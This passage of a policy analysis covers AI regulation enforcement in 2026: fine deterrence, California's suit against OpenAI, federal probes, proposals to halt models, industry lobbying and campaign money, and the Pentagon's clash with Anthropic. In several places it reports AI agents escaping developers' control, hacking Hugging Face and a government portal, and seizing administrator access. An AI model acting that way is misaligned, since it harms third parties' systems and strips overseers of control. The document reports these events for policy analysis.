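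Legislators amended SB 53 to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A single $10 million penalty would not have deterred a breach that gained the developer $20 million either, but penalties for two violations would have cancelled the gain.

### What the simple model leaves out

A court may take away the profits as well as impose a fine. A penalised company then loses F + G, so the condition for complying becomes p × (F + G) > G. With a $1 million fine and a $20 million gain, the company would comply if the chance of a penalty were above 95%. With the fine alone, even a certain penalty would not be enough. With a $30 million fine, taking away the profits lowers the required chance from 67% to 40%.

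An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can cost a company far more than a fine. If a product brings in a tenth of the company's $50 billion in annual sales, and a judge delayed it by a week, the company would lose about $96 million in sales. It might also have to rebuild its testing systems. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals could lose customers even before a judge ruled, although those customers would have less reason to leave if its rivals had had similar incidents.

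The model also treats the company as one person. An executive may gain personally from an early release through a bonus or shares, while the company pays the fine years later. Personal liability would change the executive's incentives. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable alongside OpenAI.

Repeated violations make detection more likely. If each breach has a 10% chance of discovery, a company that commits ten has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once. But if each breach earned $20 million, one $3 million fine would barely reduce the $200 million total. The higher chance of detection deters the company only if discovering one breach leads investigators to the others, or if a judge orders the company to stop the practice.

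### Europe's power to fine

The European Commission's AI Office does not appear to have imposed any fines since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Some of its work may be private, since the Commission prefers to start with talks.

Four months is also a short time for such a case. The Commission must show that a developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a rough guide to the timing. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, in the first such decision under that law.

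Delay alone would do little to reduce the deterrent effect of a $1.5 billion fine. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a fine due in three years still counts as about $1.1 billion today. A low chance of a penalty or a much smaller fine would weaken deterrence more. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, the chance of a penalty needed to deter a breach worth $20 million would rise to about 13%. Developers will have little evidence of how likely or how large fines will be until the Commission decides its first case.

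### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

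International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

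The case depends largely on what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also describes a swarm of agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

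OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Some of these incidents may have been minor, and not all were confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

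OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since July. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. Their disclosures may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but they could also help the state, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee.

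### What the state could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up any profits it obtained through unfair competition. The orders would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

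The penalties could be trivial or enormous, again depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted one violation for each of a million customers misled by OpenAI's safety statements, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. California courts have accepted very high counts before. In 2020 a judge counted more than 270,000 violations of this law and a related one in Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and ordered the company to pay $344 million. An appeal court later reduced the total to $302 million.

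The suit could also uncover more information. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened, according to Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). An early settlement could keep much of that evidence private.

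No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

### Why California used general law

SB 53 was poorly suited to the case. State officials had already concluded that the attack was not a reportable incident under that law. According to the same Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm. The state could still have accused OpenAI under SB 53 of breaking its published framework, and the complaint alleges that the company broke its internal policies. But SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine, while general law lets a judge order changes and take away profits.

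General law is probably also harder for Congress to displace by accident. Saxena reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on how companies build models but left in place consumer protection laws that apply to every business. A developer could still argue that a court order about training is the kind of state regulation Congress meant to stop.

General law, however, gives developers little guidance in advance. SB 53 states that a company must publish a framework, but the Unfair Competition Law does not specify how closely the company must monitor an agent during a test. If Bonta wins, the judge's order could become a standard that other developers follow to avoid a similar suit. If he loses because the court finds that such testing is not a nuisance, developers may conclude that they can continue it until the legislature acts.

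### The federal inquiry and the nonprofits' suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation across the AI industry. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

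The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order against the company, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Facebook, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 order. An FTC order would therefore mainly deter a developer's second offence, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records, which would make it easier for them to sue.

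On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

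The nonprofits have a harder case than Bonta. Private groups that sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, while the attorney general does not. Bonta can also point to a specific attack and ask for specific safeguards. The nonprofits are asking a judge to stop an entire line of research because of harm that has not yet happened, and the judge may well decide that only a legislature should do that. Still, the companies would have to explain why their leaders' warnings do not describe an unfair risk to the public.

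### Who could stop a dangerous model

Fines and most lawsuits come after the harm. Several proposals would let somebody halt a model first, but they differ on who would decide.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they must establish | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | That restricting or withdrawing the model is necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline; applies only to the European market |
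| California's general law, in force | State judge, at the attorney general's request | An unfair practice or a public nuisance | Possibly days for an emergency order; months or years for a final one |
| FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as the secretary acts |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Up to three days for an evaluator's warning, then the time needed for a court order |

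Under Anthropic's draft, the danger must also come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, Business Today reports. No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would appear to rule out a repeat of the export restrictions that led Anthropic to shut off two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

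None of these powers would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It was over before OpenAI knew about it, and it did far less harm than either American proposal requires. Officials could use a halting power more effectively against a planned release, or against a developer that kept running a model after a warning.

An order to stop an AI system is of little use if the company's engineers need a week to find every running copy. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down their advanced systems, including by cutting off users. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also wants a pause mechanism in national law, The Next Web reports.

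### Speed and judicial control

The best argument for letting an official act without a court order is that some decisions cannot be reversed. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights on a Friday evening, a judge's order on Monday would come too late. An agency with technical staff could also understand an evaluator's warning faster than a judge who had never seen one, and might be able to act on classified evidence without first arranging for a court to hear it.

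But officials do not always use the powers they have. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department took about 17 months to restrict other suppliers from doing so. In September, WLRN reports, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Commerce Secretary who answers to him might never suspend a model because of that risk. Anthropic's draft has the same weakness, because a judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked.

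Judicial control also protects against the opposite danger, that an official will use the power too readily. Suspending all the products of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would cost it over $4 billion a month and cut off everyone who relies on them. A president could threaten this to punish a company that refused a government contract. If officials had to go to court, they would have to present evidence to a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection because it has already been through a suspension and a dispute with the Defense Department, but other developers and their customers would benefit too.

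Requiring a judge's approval need not cause a long delay. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, sometimes before hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The bigger obstacle in Anthropic's draft may be proving that more than 50 deaths are imminent. This is hard when experts disagree about what a model can do, and a judge who is unsure will probably refuse the order.

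Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary suspend a model for 72 hours, after which the suspension would lapse unless a judge extended it. American surveillance law works similarly. In an emergency, the US Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. Congress would also have to forbid the secretary from renewing a lapsed suspension without new evidence. Otherwise, the secretary could keep a model offline indefinitely by issuing repeated suspensions.

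## Can money or executive power bend the rules?

Companies can try to get rules they dislike rewritten, and a president can leave such rules unenforced or use other powers to get around them. Much of this is legitimate, since companies know things about their models that legislators need to hear, and voters elect presidents to set priorities. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term regulatory capture only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. The term therefore doesn't cover cases where a company persuades a legislature to pass a better law, or where a legislature passes a bad law that no company wanted.

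### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from Congress, universities and think tanks, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which channels of influence mattered most.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It means steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, for example by warning that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. Companies can also publish their own safety policies, which then become the obvious template for a law. The state laws passed since then require each developer to write its own framework. That may be a result of agenda-setting, or it may just be a sensible idea. Wei and colleagues say agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

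Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in thirteen interviews and industry funding of academic research in ten. In nine, they described companies withholding information that regulators need or publicising only flattering examples. They named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence in only four. Congressional staff who expect to work for a company later may also treat it more leniently now. The experts disagreed about how common this was, but one predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry.

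Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. Their views predate all of the state frontier laws and are impressions of influence that mostly happens in private. A newer paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives a much more alarming account and counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms. But to meet the definition of capture, each instance must also produce a worse policy, which the count does not measure.

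Companies could in theory bury US agencies in technical material through the written comments that agencies must normally invite before they issue a rule. These comments are public, so the tactic is easy to study. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It found roughly the opposite, with business comments containing fewer than half as many citations as comments of equal length from universities or civil society groups. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to them.

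This counts against one theory of capture but doesn't rule out others. A company with good access to officials may not need to write a well-sourced comment. Agencies also often acknowledge comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### The money in the 2026 elections

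Campaign money has become far more important since those interviews. Most of it has gone through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections because of a 2010 Supreme Court decision.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules in place of state ones, told the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million between August and December 2025. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported more than $125 million for that year, which probably includes pledges. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses the official filings, shows that the group had received $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Four people gave $75 million of that. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna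 gave $12.5 million each.

The rival network, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the network's Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Other donors gave millions without disclosing their names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic has barred the network from spending some of Anthropic's money on elections, but such a condition can free other donations for campaigning. Both companies say they are independent of the political groups. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests.

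| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figures for the group's spending.

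Voters often could not tell that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned from the start to campaign on issues such as immigration and the economy. The donors could be just as hard to identify. Building the Future, a newer committee in the same network, spent $2.5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. On 1 December, Transformer still showed no money raised by that committee because the fundraising figures ran only to 30 September.

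### Why the results don't show what the money did

Leading the Future won 85% of its races, but it mostly backed people who were likely to win. Fox News described two of its Senate candidates as frontrunners. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. If each of the 48 candidates had an 85% chance of winning without any help, about 41 would have won. Public First's lower success rate may reflect harder races.

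Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but the pro-regulation side spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent against him. The attacks may have worked anyway, or he might have lost even without any AI money in the race, and one race isn't enough to tell. A Montana candidate who lost a Republican primary by 30 points also blamed the $877,000 that Leading the Future's network spent supporting his opponent, but such a large margin probably had other causes too.

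The money could also influence legislation without changing any election. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores may quietly drop a bill, which election results wouldn't show. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that when Andreessen and Horowitz's firm announced its plans for political donations in 2023, many elected officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

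Blocking a bill also takes fewer allies than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His group could therefore block a bill with 41 senators, even if it failed to persuade the rest. But it cannot count on everyone it helped. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

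### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

Influence is easier to trace in New York's law because several versions of its text are public. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the bill and substituted language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies had been urging her to move the bill closer to SB 53. In the same week, Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores.

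The RAISE Act's sponsors negotiated the return of some provisions before Governor Hochul signed it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargaining, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains the amendments that followed in March 2026.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | Final law | How it changed |
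|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties | Those that spend enough on computing power | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Hochul proposed California's test, and the sponsors failed to restore theirs |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban | Hochul removed it, and the sponsors failed to restore it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, including when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | Hochul proposed 15 days, and the sponsors won back 72 hours |
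| Safety plans | Detailed standards that reasonably reduce the risk | A plan that describes in detail how the developer handles risks | Hochul removed the standards, and the sponsors strengthened her wording |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | The March amendments brought them closer to California's |

The rewrite also affected distilled models, which are trained to copy other models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost over $5 million. SB 53, the template for the new text, has no such rule.

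There is a fairly good case for calling this capture. The companies wanted the Californian model and largely got it, and City & State reports that developers had already secured significant changes to California's law, SB 53. The lower fines also leave New York with a deterrent almost as weak as California's.

Hochul's own reason, given in her signing memorandum and quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable complaint about a ban on "unreasonable" risk, because two honest experts could apply the ban differently to the same model. But it is a much weaker reason for replacing a test of computing costs with a test of revenue, since both are specific. Still, matching another large state's law does make compliance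 cheaper, an elected legislature accepted the deal, and the bill's sponsors called the result a victory.

The public record shows what the companies asked for and what the governor did, but not whether she would have done the same if they hadn't asked.

### One national standard or none

Companies that fail to stop a state law can ask Congress to override it. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed federal preemption of state AI laws, and Meta, Google and IBM also pressed for national rules. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. More than 100 organisations, officials and experts objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

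President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order in December 2025. The order directed federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. It exempted laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a state from passing a new law, even if the federal government would lose in court.

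There are good arguments for a single standard. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so fifty sets of definitions would mostly add legal work. Large states can also end up setting rules for people who cannot vote there. Federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that most states lack.

These arguments are weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws now share most of their definitions. A developer can generally comply with all three by following the strictest, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours and paying for the Illinois audit. Rewriting the RAISE Act removed much of the conflict that preemption is supposed to resolve.

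The main objection is that state laws could end before federal rules replace them. There is no comprehensive federal AI law to replace them now, and Hunt's arithmetic suggests how hard it would be to pass one. A moratorium on its own would leave frontier developers subject only to voluntary commitments and general consumer law. Even a bill that created federal audits could leave a gap. If Congress cancelled the state audits in January 2027 and the first federal verifier reported in January 2029, developers would avoid the Illinois audit requirement that starts in 2028 and have nothing in its place for a year.

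Congress can choose how far preemption goes. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within five days. As a ceiling, it would displace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one, while as a floor it would displace only California's and let New York keep its stricter deadline. The Great American AI Act draft would have suspended state laws on how companies build models. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would now preempt only less stringent state laws. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal system was running, which would keep a national standard while avoiding a gap between state and federal rules.

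### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Presidents can also pressure a company directly. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

- 27 February: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk and bars military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with it. He allows six months to move to another provider.
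- 5 March: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the designation is not "legally sound" and promises to sue.
- March: A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the government's action.
- 8 April: An appeals court in Washington declines to pause a separate designation under a different statute, but agrees to hear that case quickly.
- 27 August: The California judge, Rita Lin, rules that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.
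- 3 September: A Pentagon official says Anthropic is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth's stated reason, that soldiers should not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". There is a serious argument here, because a private company should not decide what an elected government's army may lawfully do, and the government does not have to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The March ruling left the department free to use other contractors, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

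But the ban went well beyond choosing another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". No statute requires a developer to sell its model for every lawful purpose, so the ban would have punished Anthropic for refusing terms that Congress had never imposed.

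The courts restrained the government only partly. The full ruling came on the day Hegseth's six-month period ended, so without the temporary block in March, the Pentagon could have finished replacing Anthropic by then. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still called Anthropic a risk in September. The separate designation in Washington probably explains why it could. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

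### Export controls and voluntary testing

Anthropic shut off two models from 12 June to 1 July because of federal export restrictions. The main export-control statute exempts the government's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. The March ruling applied a standard from that law when it called the Pentagon's action "arbitrary and capricious". A company fighting an export restriction would have to rely mainly on other grounds, such as the Constitution. The government could therefore find it easier to stop a model with export controls than with a procurement ban, whether its reasons were good or bad.

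Trump's June 2026 order on model testing looks milder because it is voluntary. Developers may submit new models to the government, and the director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests, which ones count as "covered frontier models". The government can then have exclusive access to those models for up to 30 days before a wider release. This could help it prepare defences against a model that finds security flaws. However, a company that has just watched the government ban a competitor may not feel free to refuse, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply the classified tests evenly. The next president could also cancel the scheme with a signature, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

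Executive discretion can help a company as well as hurt it. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia had no political action committee of its own. Lau and colleagues report that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board in November 2026 to reinstate Huang, who had resigned. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions on Megaspeed, and the department defends those decisions. This doesn't prove a bargain between Nvidia and the administration, but a company with such access may gain more from one meeting than from $50 million of advertising.

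### Elections as a correction

Voters gave the AI industry some reason for caution in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would harm society more than help it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress, and so did Manny Rutinel, who shaped Colorado's AI law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, although Leading the Future's network had put $4.8 million into the race through two campaign arms.

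Public pressure had an effect before election day too. After Bores's defeat, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

Democrats gained seats nearly everywhere, for many reasons, and took the House by at least 259 to 173, so the whole result shouldn't be read as a verdict on AI. Public First's victories were also partly victories for one AI company's money over another's. Anthropic says it wants stricter rules because they are necessary, but it also sells itself as the safer developer and might gain from them.

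Elections correct some kinds of influence better than others. Most of the public already supported regulation when Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll from that September in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Her rewrite still removed the ban on dangerous models. Voters can punish a senator who supports an unpopular data centre, but very few will ever hear that a state replaced a computing-cost test with a revenue test.

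### How to tell capture from persuasion

Better records would help most. New York could publish every request it receives to change an AI bill, including those made in meetings, along with the reasons given and any donations or job offers from the requesters. Experts could then rate the evidence behind each request without knowing who made it.

Suppose companies and civil society groups each requested 100 changes to a law, with equally good evidence. If legislators accepted 40 from the companies and 35 from the other groups, chance could easily explain the difference. If they accepted 40 and 10, something other than the evidence would be helping the companies. Researchers would still have to show that the accepted changes made the law worse, for example because a narrower definition left serious incidents unreported.

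Researchers could run a second test in the new Congress. They could record what the 41 winners backed by Leading the Future said about state AI laws before they received its help, and match each of them with a similar member who received none. If the backed members voted for preemption much more often than unbacked members who had held the same views, the money would be a likely cause. If both groups voted alike, Leading the Future probably spent much of its $54 million on people who would have voted the same way without its help.
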